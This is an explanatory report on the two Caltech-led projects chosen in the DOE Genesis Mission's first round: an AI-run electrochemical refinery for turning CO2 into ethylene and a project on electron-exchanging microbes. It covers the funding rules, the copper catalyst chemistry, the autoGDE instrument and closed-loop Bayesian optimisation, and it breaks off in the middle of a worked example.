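# The two Caltech-led projects selected in the Genesis Mission's first funding round

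## What was selected in July 2026, and what selection means

The US Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July 2026 for the Genesis Mission, its national programme to speed up research with AI, supercomputers and laboratory instruments. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) leads two of them. Both rely on AI but otherwise have little in common. Theodor Agapie, a chemist, leads a project on making useful chemicals with electricity. Victoria Orphan, a geobiologist, leads one on microbes that live without oxygen and pass electrons to one another.

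| Official title | Lead scientist | Partner institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Enabled Electrochemical Refinery | Theodor Agapie, Caltech | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory; LILA Sciences | Build an automated laboratory in which AI chooses and runs experiments that turn carbon dioxide, and later other raw materials, into valuable chemicals. |
| AI-Driven Prediction of Emerging Microbial Phenotypes in Electrogenic Consortia Across Scales | Victoria Orphan, Caltech | Argonne National Laboratory; University of Georgia; Dayhoff Labs | Predict how communities of electron-exchanging microbes behave in their real surroundings, which a list of their genes does not reveal. |

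The refinery's title comes from the Department of Energy's (2026) list of selected projects, posted on 22 July. The microbial project's title and partners come from the DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), an August summary of the biological and environmental selections. Caltech described both projects and named the refinery's partners in one announcement. In the microbial project's title, "phenotype" means the traits and behavior of an organism or community, as opposed to the genes it carries, and an "electrogenic consortium" is a community of microbes that pass electrons outside their cells.

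### The programme and its first call

The Genesis Mission began with Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It centres on a shared computing platform, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) presents as a way to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets that are now separate.

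On 17 March 2026 the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for funding under the programme. The call, DE-FOA-0003612, offered an expected $293.76 million across 21 topics, from advanced manufacturing to nuclear physics. *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the text of the call, divides each topic into narrower focus areas. An institution could lead only one application in each focus area, and an application for the smaller kind of award had to stay within a single area, so Caltech's two projects must have competed in different areas.

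Orphan's project belongs to the focus area "Genotype to Phenotype", within the biotechnology topic. Agapie's falls under advanced manufacturing, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory lists it among the projects the lab has joined. The department's list of winners doesn't give focus areas, but the closest match in that topic is "Agentic AI-Driven Chemical Manufacturing", for which the department wanted AI agents that could reason about chemistry and work with self-driving laboratories.

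An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In a laboratory, it might pick an experiment, send the instrument instructions to run it, and use the result to pick another. A program that only forecasts how much ethylene a given set of conditions will yield is not an agent, because a person still has to decide what to do with the forecasts. The refinery team plans to use an agent. In describing the microbial project, Caltech mentions models and better readings of genes, but no agent.

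Applications for the smaller awards closed on 1 May, after a short extension, and the Department of Energy announced its selections less than twelve weeks later. Its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), put the total at 278 projects: 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organisations. The department called the response the largest to any funding opportunity in its history, but did not say in the announcement how many teams had applied, so readers can infer little about how selective it was.

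Besides money, the department promised the selected teams access to the shared platform, including frameworks for building AI agents, advanced models from industry partners and time on high-performance computers. In return, under the call, teams should put their data and models on the platform when practical, where "other appropriately authorized users" can find and reuse them. Because this is sharing within the programme rather than publication, outsiders may see less of what either project produces than other Genesis Mission teams do.

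### Phase I: nine months and at most $750,000

Both Caltech projects received Phase I awards, which give a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether an AI-based way of working deserves larger funding. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) states that this sum covers the whole team and all costs, including institutional overheads for buildings and administration. The maximum award comes to about $83,000 a month. The refinery project alone has at least seven named investigators at three institutions, so the award pays for trying out a method and leaves little for large new equipment.

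There is good evidence that both projects are Phase I awards, though it is more direct for the refinery than for Orphan's project. LILA's *Powering American Science* (2026), the company's own account of its part in the programme, describes the refinery as a Phase I award. For Orphan's project, Agarwal's *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE's First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*, from the Association of American Universities, quotes the journal *Science* as reporting that all but one of the July winners would receive Phase I funding. Orphan's project is therefore Phase I, because the exception is Prometheus, a nuclear energy project at Idaho National Laboratory, to which the department gave a three-year Phase II award of $60 million, as reported in Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

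The budget supports *Science*'s account. If 277 projects each received between $500,000 and $750,000, they would cost about $139 million to $208 million. Adding Prometheus brings the total to between $199 million and $268 million, which is within the $293.76 million in the call. The remainder would not have funded many of the larger awards.

Neither project's budget is public. The department's list contains names, titles and addresses but no dollar amounts, and neither Caltech nor LILA gave any. The range of $500,000 to $750,000 is therefore the best available figure for each.

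A later entry for Caltech in a spending database might not show all of a team's funding. In its *Informational Webinar* (2026) slides for applicants, the Department of Energy said it would take a national laboratory's share out of the lead institution's award and send it to the laboratory directly. If the department does this for these teams, a figure for Caltech's award would leave out whatever Berkeley Lab or Argonne receives.

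The department told applicants to budget for 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027, but it did not announce the selections until 22 July, three weeks after that period was due to start. The actual start date of the nine months depends on each award's agreement.

### Who must be on the team, and what companies pay

The department did not want universities to apply alone. Every Phase I team had to include partners from at least two of three categories:

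- a Department of Energy national laboratory or scientific user facility (a large research installation open to outside scientists)
- industry
- universities, non-profit organisations and others

The lead institution counts as a partner, so a team of a university and one national laboratory would qualify, but a team of only two national laboratories would not. A partner does not have to receive any money, as long as it makes an intellectual contribution that the team describes in its proposal.

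Both Caltech teams exceed the minimum by including all three categories. In the refinery project, Caltech is the university, Berkeley Lab the national laboratory and LILA Sciences the company. In the microbial project, Caltech and the University of Georgia are the universities, Argonne is the national laboratory and Dayhoff Labs is the company.

The department "envisioned" that its funding for all the companies on a team could reach up to 20% of the total requested budget. The wording is soft, so the figure is best read as a rough ceiling. It would be $150,000 on a $750,000 project and $100,000 on a $500,000 project.

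A company must also pay part of the cost of its own portion of the work, an obligation known as cost share. For research and development, it must pay at least 20%, from non-federal sources. Staff time and donated services can count towards this contribution, as well as cash.

For demonstration and commercial application tasks, the required share rises to 50% and applies to universities and laboratories as well as companies. The published descriptions of the Caltech projects do not suggest any such work in the first nine months.

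Whether LILA or Dayhoff Labs will receive any funding, and how much, is not public. A company that receives none would owe no cost share. Under the rules, most of any federal money for these two projects should go to the universities and national laboratories, even though a company supplies an important part of the AI in each.

### Selection and funding

Selection opens negotiations between the Department of Energy and the applicant, during which the department can end the talks and withdraw the selection for any reason. In a notice attached to both its press release and its list of projects, the department stated that choosing a team for negotiations "is not a commitment by DOE" to make the award or to pay for the work. The July announcements nevertheless read as though the money had already been paid. The department wrote of "278 awards", Caltech of projects "selected to receive first-round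 funding", and LILA of "earning Phase I awards".

In those talks, the department and each team must agree on a final budget and on whether the department pays as the team reaches set milestones or reimburses costs as they arise. The awards are made through "other transaction" agreements, a type of contract that gives the department more freedom than an ordinary research grant. The department offered applicants a fast-track version to sign as it stood, and warned that negotiating the terms would take longer. At this stage, a Phase I team must also submit a plan for managing and sharing its data, which was not required with its application.

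The most recent evidence suggests that the refinery's funding agreement may still not have been final in October. Berkeley Lab introduces its list of 39 partner projects, which includes the refinery, with the words "Pending final funding agreements between lead organizations and DOE". The page is undated, but it includes projects that the department first announced on 8 October, such as a Harvard project on error correction for quantum computers, so the laboratory must have revised it on or after that day. The phrase is weak evidence about any one project because it covers all 39, and some of the lead institutions may have signed by then.

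There is less evidence about the microbial project. The DOE Office of Science repeated the notice about negotiations in its August summary, and no later public document shows whether the award followed. The refinery project also has no public record of a signed agreement. This is not a sign of trouble, because universities do not always announce a signature and both teams may already be at work. But the evidence shows only that the two projects were selected, not that they were funded.

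### Other Caltech work in the programme

Besides these two projects, several others selected in July have Caltech faculty among their named investigators, on subjects ranging from new physics to network traffic, but other institutions lead them. The rules encouraged this overlap by limiting each scientist to one application as lead investigator while allowing any number as a senior team member.

The other source of confusion is a catalyst project that Caltech announced on 8 October 2026. That day the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the year's total as 297 projects, although the earlier 278 and these 18 add up to 296. By then the department preferred the term "Super Intelligence" to "AI", which it had used in July. Caltech's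 *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026) says the catalyst work grew out of the Liquid Sunlight Alliance, a research programme on new fuels and valuable chemicals. The refinery also has roots in the alliance, since Joel Haber, whose group built the refinery's main instrument, is a team leader there.

The SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, probably leads the catalyst project, rather than Caltech. SLAC (2026) announced on the same day that it would lead a Genesis Mission project on catalysis that connects AI directly with experiments. The illustration in Caltech's announcement shows data flowing from an X-ray beamline, through AI, to better catalysts, and SLAC specialises in X-ray research. The match is an inference from the date, the subject and the illustration. SLAC's project is clearly separate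 from the refinery project, because Berkeley Lab is a partner in both and lists SLAC's under autonomous laboratories and Caltech's under advanced manufacturing.

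## The electrochemical refinery: its aim, chemistry and partners

The refinery project aims to make valuable chemicals with electricity, whereas today's chemical industry relies mostly on heat. The team will start by turning carbon dioxide (CO₂) into products such as ethylene and ethanol. Caltech expects the system to handle other raw materials later, including some that contain nitrogen or sulfur, but neither Caltech nor LILA has named a product for that stage. A nitrogen-containing material might, for example, allow the system to make urea, which chemists have already made in small amounts from CO₂ and nitrate.

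Ethylene is a sensible first product because industry needs so much of it, above all to make the plastic polyethylene. Manufacturers now make it by steam cracking, which heats hydrocarbons from oil or natural gas to around 800 °C. LILA has a second Genesis Mission project, with Northwestern University and Argonne, that also turns captured carbon into ethylene, and then into polyethylene. The Caltech project is less tied to one product. Agapie thinks electrochemistry could yield chemicals to rival much of what industry now makes, and wants a faster way to search the vast range of possible reaction conditions.

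### Which part of the call the project answers

Berkeley Lab places the project under advanced manufacturing, a topic with six focus areas. The closest match is the first, 1-A, "Agentic AI-Driven Chemical Manufacturing". For this area, the DOE Office of Science asked teams to combine AI agents, self-driving laboratories and digital twins (computer models updated to match a real system) to "investigate, predict, discover, and deploy" new processes, catalysts and types of reaction. The department also wanted the work to use domestic resources and affect the supply of chemical building blocks that industry needs in bulk.

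Caltech's description closely fits this focus area. It includes AI agents, a "self-driving electrochemical lab", digital twins and ethylene, a bulk chemical building block. Four of the other focus areas concern materials processing, parts for fusion and similar energy systems, existing industrial plants, and factory floors. The last, 1-F, mentions electrochemical devices but concerns how to manufacture them, and the department expected national laboratories to lead most of that work.

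The funding history also suggests that the project belongs to 1-A. Basic Energy Sciences, the office responsible for 1-A, funds the Liquid Sunlight Alliance, according to the acknowledgements in *In Situ Deposited Polyaromatic Layer Generates Robust Copper Catalyst for Selective Electrochemical CO₂ Reduction*. The refinery's main instrument came out of that alliance. The project therefore almost certainly belongs to 1-A, although no public document assigns it there. The announced plan includes every element of 1-A except deployment, since Caltech and LILA both describe discovery and optimisation in a laboratory.

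### How a gas diffusion electrode works

An electrochemical cell has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a liquid or membrane that carries ions. A power supply pushes electrons into the cathode, where CO₂ and water take them up and form new molecules. At the anode, water gives up electrons and releases oxygen.

The difficulty is getting enough CO₂ to the cathode. *CO2 Reduction to CO with 19% Efficiency in a Solar-Driven Gas Diffusion Electrode Flow Cell* gives the solubility of CO₂ in water at room temperature as only about 33.4 millimoles per litre. In a simple tank of electrolyte, the dissolved CO₂ must also diffuse through a still layer of liquid next to the cathode. If that layer is 0.1 millimetres thick, a rough calculation gives a maximum current density of about 37 milliamperes per square centimetre (mA/cm²), even if every CO₂ molecule that arrived became ethylene. A commercial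 cell would need roughly 300 mA/cm².

A gas diffusion electrode avoids the problem by delivering CO₂ as a gas. It has a thin layer of catalyst on one side of a porous, water-repellent sheet, often made of the plastic PTFE. CO₂ enters from the dry side and travels through the pores to the catalyst, which touches the liquid electrolyte. The reaction takes place where the gas, electrolyte and catalyst meet, in a zone less than 100 nanometres thick. Gaseous products such as ethylene leave through the pores, while ethanol mostly stays in the electrolyte.

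All this depends on the pores staying dry. When electrolyte seeps into them, which engineers call flooding, CO₂ can no longer reach the catalyst and the cell makes hydrogen from water instead. Fuel cells have used gas diffusion electrodes for years, but their reactions don't have a dozen possible products, as CO₂ reduction does. *Gas Diffusion Electrodes for Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, a review that Adam Weber of the refinery team co-wrote, notes that poor selectivity in a CO₂ cell leads to costly separation afterwards.

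### Why copper makes so many products

On copper, CO₂ first loses an oxygen atom and becomes carbon monoxide (CO) attached to the metal. Silver and gold bind CO so weakly that it drifts off as the final product. Platinum binds it so tightly that it rarely reacts further, and the cell makes mostly hydrogen. Copper's grip is in between, so CO can leave, or it can stay long enough to pick up hydrogen and become methane or to join a second CO. Joining two COs can lead to ethylene, ethanol and other molecules with two or more carbon atoms, which chemists write as C₂₊.

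Ethylene and ethanol compete especially closely. Their half-reactions at the cathode are:

2 CO₂ + 8 H₂O + 12 e⁻ → C₂H₄ (ethylene) + 12 OH⁻

2 CO₂ + 9 H₂O + 12 e⁻ → C₂H₅OH (ethanol) + 12 OH⁻

Each product takes two CO₂ molecules and 12 electrons to make, and the two differ only by one molecule of water. Their routes share early steps and separate only after the carbon atoms have joined, when the intermediate either loses its last oxygen atom or keeps it. Which product forms depends on finer details at the copper surface, so an operator cannot choose between them simply by supplying more or fewer electrons.

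### Four measures that pull against one another

Faradaic efficiency is the share of the electric charge passed that ends up in a given product. To calculate it, chemists multiply the moles of product (n) by the electrons each molecule takes (z) and by the Faraday constant (F, 96,485 coulombs per mole of electrons), then divide by the total charge (Q):

Faradaic efficiency = n × z × F / Q

Current density is the current divided by the electrode's area, and shows how fast the cell works. Durability is how long the cell keeps up its performance. Selectivity is how strongly a reaction favours one product over others. Researchers usually report it as a faradaic efficiency, the share of the electric charge that goes into making a given product, which can be very different from that product's share of the molecules made.

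In a hypothetical cell, 200 mA flows through 1 cm² of electrode for an hour, giving a charge of 0.2 amperes × 3,600 seconds, or 720 coulombs. At 50% faradaic efficiency, 360 coulombs go into ethylene, which is 3.73 millimoles of electrons. Each ethylene molecule takes 12 electrons, so the cell makes about 0.31 millimoles of ethylene, or 9 milligrams. If the other 360 coulombs all went into hydrogen, which takes only two electrons per molecule, the cell would also make 1.87 millimoles of hydrogen. Ethylene would then account for half of the charge but only one in seven of the product molecules.

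Raising the current makes more product per hour, but only while enough CO₂ reaches the catalyst. Beyond that point, a growing share of the current produces hydrogen instead. A higher current also needs a higher voltage, so each molecule of product takes more energy to make.

The half-reactions show that making ethylene can also waste CO₂. Each molecule of ethylene leaves behind 12 hydroxide ions, and every two of those can bind one CO₂ as carbonate. In the worst case, a cell loses six molecules of CO₂ for every two it converts, so only a quarter of the CO₂ it consumes becomes ethylene. Strong alkali helps copper make ethylene but adds to this loss. *Molecules on heterogeneous catalysts improve ethylene electrosynthesis*, by the researchers behind the main coating experiment, describes an earlier cell of theirs that reached 70% faradaic efficiency for ethylene in concentrated potassium hydroxide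 but wasted much of its CO₂. It puts CO₂ use in their later, neutral cell at about 100%. That figure seems too high, because the reaction makes hydroxide at the electrode even when the electrolyte starts out neutral.

Acid turns carbonate back into CO₂, but it also supplies the hydrogen ions from which unwanted hydrogen forms. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe flooding, in which liquid enters the pores, as the limit on how long acidic cells last. Ethanol, a desired product, can shorten a cell's life because it lowers the electrolyte's surface tension, which makes flooding more likely. The copper also dissolves and redeposits in new shapes. In *Role of the Copper Microstructure on Ethylene Stability during CO2 Electrolysis*, Kok, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common explanation for lost selectivity and call catalyst lifetime a primary technical bottleneck.

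These measures matter to a factory because they affect cost. According to Chen (2026), the two main energy costs of making ethylene this way are running the cell and separating the ethylene from unreacted gas and by-products. A cell that excels on one measure can therefore still be a poor way to make ethylene. LILA says the refinery's AI will optimise selectivity, efficiency and durability together.

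### What an organic coating does

The refinery will begin with metal catalysts that carry a thin organic coating, which can change the products without changing the metal. *Electrocatalysis at Organic–Metal Interfaces* reports tests of several coatings on copper. Coatings that readily give up hydrogen ions favoured hydrogen, water-attracting ones favoured formic acid, and water-repellent ones with a positive charge favoured CO.

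Agapie and Jonas Peters, another Caltech chemist on the refinery team, had been working on coatings that favour larger molecules. In 2017 their groups reported a film that helped copper foil make C₂₊ products, but the faradaic efficiency for ethylene was only about 40%, at a very low current density of 0.5 mA/cm². They then worked with a group at the University of Toronto to find out why the film worked and to design a better one. *Molecular tuning of CO2-to-ethylene conversion* (Li, Thevenon and colleagues, 2020) describes the result.

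The Caltech chemists made 11 related salts, called N-arylpyridiniums, and the researchers used each one to coat copper on a porous PTFE sheet. When current flows, the molecules join in pairs and form a film that does not dissolve in water. The films differed in how readily they donate electrons. In a flow cell with neutral potassium bicarbonate, the moderate donors gave the most ethylene.

To explain this peak, the team looked at where CO sits on the copper. A CO molecule can stand on top of one copper atom or form a bridge between two. Raman spectroscopy, which identifies molecules by how they scatter laser light, showed more CO in the "atop" position on coated copper than on bare copper, and the atop share grew as the film donated more electrons. Computer calculations gave an energy barrier of 0.72 electronvolts for joining one atop and one bridging CO, compared with 0.82 for joining two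 bridging ones. By the standard formula for reaction rates, that difference alone would make the first route roughly 50 times faster at room temperature. The best surface therefore has CO in both positions, and a film that donates too strongly puts too much of it in the atop position.

The team used this idea to design a twelfth molecule with more nitrogen sites to hold CO in place. At the same voltage, the coated and bare electrodes performed as follows:

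| Faradaic efficiency at −0.83 volts | Bare copper | Copper with the twelfth coating |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 37% | 72% |
| Carbon monoxide | 35% | 5% |

The two products together accounted for a similar share of the charge in each case, 72% and 77%, and the other CO₂ products barely changed. So the coating works mainly by keeping CO on the surface until it becomes ethylene. Tests with labelled CO₂ confirmed that the carbon in the products came from the gas, not the film. The coated electrode reached a current density of 232 mA/cm² for ethylene alone, hundreds of times more than the 2017 foil.

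The often-quoted 190-hour run used a different device, a membrane-electrode assembly, which presses the electrodes against a membrane to reduce electrical losses. The total current density was about 120 mA/cm², and 64% of the charge went into ethylene. The energy efficiency was 20%, which is the ideal voltage of 1.15 volts multiplied by 0.64 and divided by the 3.65 volts applied. By the same figures, making a kilogram of ethylene would take about 65 kilowatt-hours of electricity before any separation, compared with an ideal minimum of 13. The cell made a little over 6 grams of ethylene in the 190 hours.

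### Later work at Caltech

More recent studies complicate the explanation. Li and colleagues found that their film did not slow the movement of reactants and ions. But in *Organic Additive-derived Films on Cu Electrodes Promote Electrochemical CO₂ Reduction to C₂₊*, Caltech chemists attribute much of their film's benefit to slowing hydrogen ions on their way to the copper. This held back hydrogen production and let more than 70% of the charge go into C₂₊ products at pH 2.

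*In Situ Spectroscopic Studies of Electrolyte and Organic Films Effects on Electrochemical CO₂ Reduction* (Hicks, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Peters's group, adds that films change how positive ions in the electrolyte affect the reaction, partly by altering the structure of the water at the surface. Among the mixed-ingredient films Hicks tested, those with a small amount of amine, a nitrogen-containing group that concentrates CO₂ near the copper, were the most selective for ethylene in acidic, neutral and alkaline electrolytes.

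These findings need not conflict, because the films and electrolytes differ. They suggest that a coating's effect depends on the electrolyte, so researchers can't pick the best coating first and the best electrolyte afterwards. This is a good reason to test many combinations.

The composition of the gas also matters, because exhaust from a power station contains oxygen, which takes up electrons meant for CO₂. Lai (2026) released the dataset *autoGDE chronoamperometry data on organic film-modified copper* in May, with measurements for a paper on organic films that, according to its title, improve CO₂ reduction in simulated exhaust gas and inhibit the reaction with oxygen. The data came from the refinery's own instrument and resemble the existing CO₂ experiments on which Caltech says LILA will train its algorithm. Whether this dataset will be among them is not public.

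### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Other groups have since surpassed the 2020 experiment, though seldom on every measure at once. Nanowerk's *Silver nanowire electrodes achieve 86% efficiency in CO2 to ethylene conversion* (April 2026) describes a three-layer electrode from the Korean university KAIST, designed to resist flooding. Despite the headline, the 86% covers all multi-carbon products, so it isn't comparable with 72% for ethylene alone. An earlier catalyst made of copper and a polyamine reached 87% for ethylene itself.

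ECO2Fuel's *CO2-to-fuel technology with high-performance and stability MEAs* (2026) reported more than 800 hours of operation at 300 mA/cm². That is over four times as long as the Toronto and Caltech cell ran, at two and a half times its current density. About 70% of the current went into carbon-based products of all kinds. A cell stack fed with pure water had earlier run for over 1,000 hours, but at 50% faradaic efficiency for ethylene.

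Some teams start from CO instead, which does not turn into carbonate as CO₂ does. Peng (2026) puts the faradaic efficiency of CO-to-ethylene cells at more than 75%, but comparing them with CO₂ cells leaves out the step of obtaining the CO.

The result closest to the refinery's approach concerns clusters of 18 copper atoms. In *Metal Active‐Site Exposure via Ligand Engineering Boosts CO2‐to‐Ethylene Conversion on Cu18 Nanoclusters*, Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made two versions with similar metal cores but different organic molecules attached. One reached about 71% selectivity for ethylene, roughly twice that of the other. Like the 2020 experiment, this is good evidence that the organic molecules deserve as much attention as the metal.

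For the refinery, 72% selectivity for ethylene is no longer a demanding target by itself. A cell that combines high selectivity with a high current, low voltage and a long life would be more useful.

### The autoGDE

The project will begin by further automating the automated gas diffusion electrode system (autoGDE), which Joel Haber's High-Throughput Experimentation group at Caltech developed. *Accelerated screening of gas diffusion electrodes for carbon dioxide reduction* (Jones, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes the instrument.

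In a conventional test, a researcher bolts together a small cell with gaskets, fills it without trapping bubbles, runs the experiment and then cleans everything. The autoGDE replaces most of this with motors, pumps and valves:

1. A motor presses the parts of the cell together, and a piston pushes the electrode against its electrical contact.
2. A vacuum draws electrolyte into the cell and removes trapped gas. The water-repellent backing keeps the liquid from passing through.
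3. CO₂ flows through the electrode while the instrument applies a chosen voltage and records the current.
4. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, measures hydrogen, methane and ethylene about 40 seconds after they form.
5. Air pushes the used electrolyte into a vial for later analysis of ethanol and other liquid products, and fresh electrolyte rinses the cell.

In 2024, people still had to cut and coat each electrode by hand, put it into its holder, place the holder in the instrument and connect the tubes and wire. Jones and colleagues thought standard laboratory robots could take over these steps. Until they do, an AI agent can choose new voltages or repeat a test without help, but a person must make each new coating.

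The builders checked the instrument with plain copper. At about −1.1 volts, 48% of the charge went into C₂₊ products and 14% into hydrogen, close to the published values of 40% and 15% for similar electrodes. A second electrode, tested on another day, gave about the same results at three voltages. This is reasonable evidence that the instrument works, but two samples of one metal provide little evidence of how consistent it would be across hundreds of coatings.

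Jones and colleagues do not report how many tests the instrument can run per day, but the number can be estimated from their timings. Each test lasted 10 minutes. Handling the liquids took 3 minutes, and assembling the cell with a new electrode took less than 1, compared with 15 to 25 minutes by hand. At that rate, the instrument could run about four tests an hour, or around 100 in a day without interruptions, if the manual steps and the analysis of liquids cause no delay. A researcher doing everything by hand would need 35 to 45 minutes per test, so the whole cycle is only about three times faster, although assembly is about 20 times faster. The larger saving may be in the researcher's time, since the instrument can run a series of tests on one electrode unattended.

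The mass spectrometer in the 2024 version could not measure CO reliably, because CO₂ breaks up inside it and produces the same signal. This matters for the refinery because CO is the product that changed most in the 2020 coating experiment. Without a direct measurement, the team would have to infer the amount of CO from the charge left over after counting the other products, and errors in measuring those would distort the result.

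Durability is a harder problem because a 10-minute test cannot show whether a coating will last for 190 hours, let alone 800. The electrode's working area is also only 0.155 cm², about 4 millimetres across. Caltech has not described how the team will measure durability. The team could run selected electrodes for much longer, but each long run would occupy an instrument that could otherwise perform hundreds of short tests.

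### The team

| Person | Position | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Theodor Agapie (lead) | Professor of chemistry, Caltech | Catalysts and organic coatings for CO₂ reduction |
| Jonas Peters | Professor of chemistry, Caltech; director of its Resnick Sustainability Institute | Organic coatings and how they affect reactions at copper surfaces |
| Karthish Manthiram | Professor of chemical engineering and chemistry, Caltech | Electrochemical synthesis, including reactions of nitrogen compounds |
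| Kara Fong | Assistant professor of chemical engineering, Caltech | Theory and simulation of electrolytes |
| John Gregoire | Research professor of applied physics and materials science, Caltech, on leave; chief autonomous science officer, LILA | Automated experiments and machine learning for materials |
| Joel Haber | Head of the High-Throughput Experimentation group, Caltech | The autoGDE and rapid testing of catalysts |
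| Adam Weber | Scientist, Berkeley Lab | Physics-based models of electrochemical cells |
| Faezeh Habib Zadeh | Senior scientist, LILA | LILA's contribution to the project |

Caltech names Haber as the head of the group behind the instrument but does not list Haber as an investigator. It says little about who will do what, except that Weber will build the digital twins and LILA will supply the learning algorithm. Weber has already modelled this kind of cell. *Membrane-Electrode Assemblies for Electrochemical Reduction of CO2 to Ethylene* (Ertugrul, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which Weber co-wrote, used a computer model to examine how a cell's components and operating conditions affect its ethylene output. Manthiram's experience with nitrogen chemistry should become more useful when the project moves beyond CO₂.

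Four of the members, Agapie, Peters, Haber and Gregoire, have worked together before on a study of coatings for light-driven electrodes, which Liquid Sunlight Alliance's *Improved selectivity and durability for CO2 photoreduction* (2022) summarises. The coatings raised selectivity for CO₂ products 30-fold and cut corrosion at least 10-fold.

Gregoire, the corresponding author of the autoGDE paper and now a senior officer at LILA, is the closest link between the university and the company. That should make it easier to connect LILA's software to the instrument. It also means that a Caltech investigator who will help judge the AI's performance is a senior officer at the company that supplies it.

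## How AI is to choose and run the electrochemical experiments

The refinery team wants the autoGDE, Caltech's automated instrument for testing electrodes, to work in a closed loop, where an algorithm uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one and the instrument runs it. Many researchers call such a laboratory "self-driving".

### What makes a loop closed

Neither automation nor prediction alone closes the loop. The 2024 version of the autoGDE ran its tests automatically, but a person decided what to test. With prediction alone, someone still has to act on the forecast.

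| Arrangement | What chooses the next test | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain automation | A person | An instrument |
| Predictive model alone | A person, who may consult the forecasts | A person or an instrument |
| Closed loop | An algorithm, using the latest results | An instrument |

Some systems react to measurements without choosing where to search, such as an instrument that repeats a test because a sensor detected an air bubble. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this feedback from a stricter kind of autonomy, in which a measured result determines a later physical experiment. The refinery's plan meets the stricter definition.

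In a closed loop, people still set the goal, decide which voltages and chemicals the algorithm may use, and judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or was caused by a leak.

### The announced order of work

Caltech describes the work in this order:

1. The team automates the autoGDE further.
2. A machine-learning algorithm from LILA Sciences trains on existing autoGDE data from CO₂ experiments.
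3. The algorithm takes in and analyses new results from the instrument.
4. It decides which experiment to do next.
5. It sends the instrument the instructions to start.

Caltech says the last three steps will happen "eventually" and gives no dates, so the project could end its first nine months with a working loop for CO₂ alone and still be consistent with the announcement.

The existing data will give the algorithm a start, but they probably cluster around conditions that already looked promising, because people chose those experiments, presumably hoping for good results. LILA also plans to train its AI on computational data, which could fill some of the gaps. The Trienens Institute's *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026) describes a good precedent, a 2020 search for copper catalysts. Sargent's team had nearly 229,000 possible binding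 sites to consider. An algorithm picked which ones to simulate, and after about 4,000 simulations it could predict how strongly the rest would bind CO. The search led to a copper-aluminium catalyst that used more than 80% of the charge to make ethylene.

Unless the team changes how the instrument handles liquid products, the algorithm will be able to use ethylene results immediately but will receive ethanol results only after a delay.

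The last step needs software that turns a decision into commands for pumps, valves and a power supply. John Gregoire of the refinery team has worked on this problem. He wrote a 2022 paper with Rahmanian and others, cited in *Self-Building Labs* (2026), on coordinating laboratory equipment for autonomous feedback loops in materials science.

In a hypothetical turn of the loop, the algorithm might select a gas that is half CO₂, a dilute potassium bicarbonate electrolyte and −0.9 volts. The software sets the gas flow, fills the cell and applies the voltage. Ten minutes later, it has measurements of the current and the amounts of hydrogen, methane and ethylene, from which it calculates each product's faradaic efficiency (its share of the electric charge). It adds these efficiencies to the data, which the algorithm uses to select the next conditions.

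### More than 10 billion combinations

Caltech and LILA both put the number of possible combinations of gases, electrolytes and operating conditions at more than 10 billion. Neither explains the count, but ten variables with ten settings each are enough to give 10 billion. The autoGDE might manage about 100 tests a day without interruptions. At that rate, testing 10 billion combinations would take about 270,000 years, and in nine months the instrument could test about one in 365,000.

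The search is easier than the figure suggests, because similar conditions usually give similar results. For example, a test at −0.90 volts also reveals a good deal about −0.91 volts. The count also depends on how finely one divides each variable. In *Artificial intelligence-driven optimization of closed-loop CO2 capture and conversion*, Kim, de Hepcée and colleagues (2026) searched just four variables, using 29 experiments. Their early example of fifteen settings for each variable would give about 50,000 combinations, but their conclusion mentions up to 9 million.

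However, the 10 billion does not seem to include the catalyst or its organic coating, since neither announcement lists them. Counting just the 12 coatings from the 2020 experiment would raise the total to 120 billion. There may be a practical reason to leave them out, since pumps and valves can change a gas or an electrolyte but not a coating.

### Choosing one test

Neither Caltech nor LILA has named the method that will choose the refinery's experiments. Caltech mentions only a machine-learning algorithm, and LILA an AI agent. Northwestern University's *Northwestern researchers selected for Genesis Mission projects* (2026) describes another Genesis Mission project, on lithium isotopes, that will use Bayesian optimisation to help researchers select materials for testing. Several published systems that run electrochemical experiments in a loop also use Bayesian optimisation, so it is a reasonable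 guide to how the refinery's algorithm might work.

Bayesian optimisation starts with a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, fitted to the results so far. For every untested combination of conditions, the model gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is small near conditions the team has already tested and grows with distance from them. A scoring rule combines the predicted result and the standard deviation, and the algorithm picks the combination of conditions with the highest score.

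A common scoring rule is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero:

Expected improvement = (μ − f) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f) / σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is its standard deviation and f is the best result so far. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

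Suppose the best faradaic efficiency for ethylene so far is 50%, and the algorithm must choose between two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted efficiency (μ) | 52% | 45% |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 2 points | 15 points |
| z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 50% | 84% | 37% |
| Calculation | 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 | −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 |
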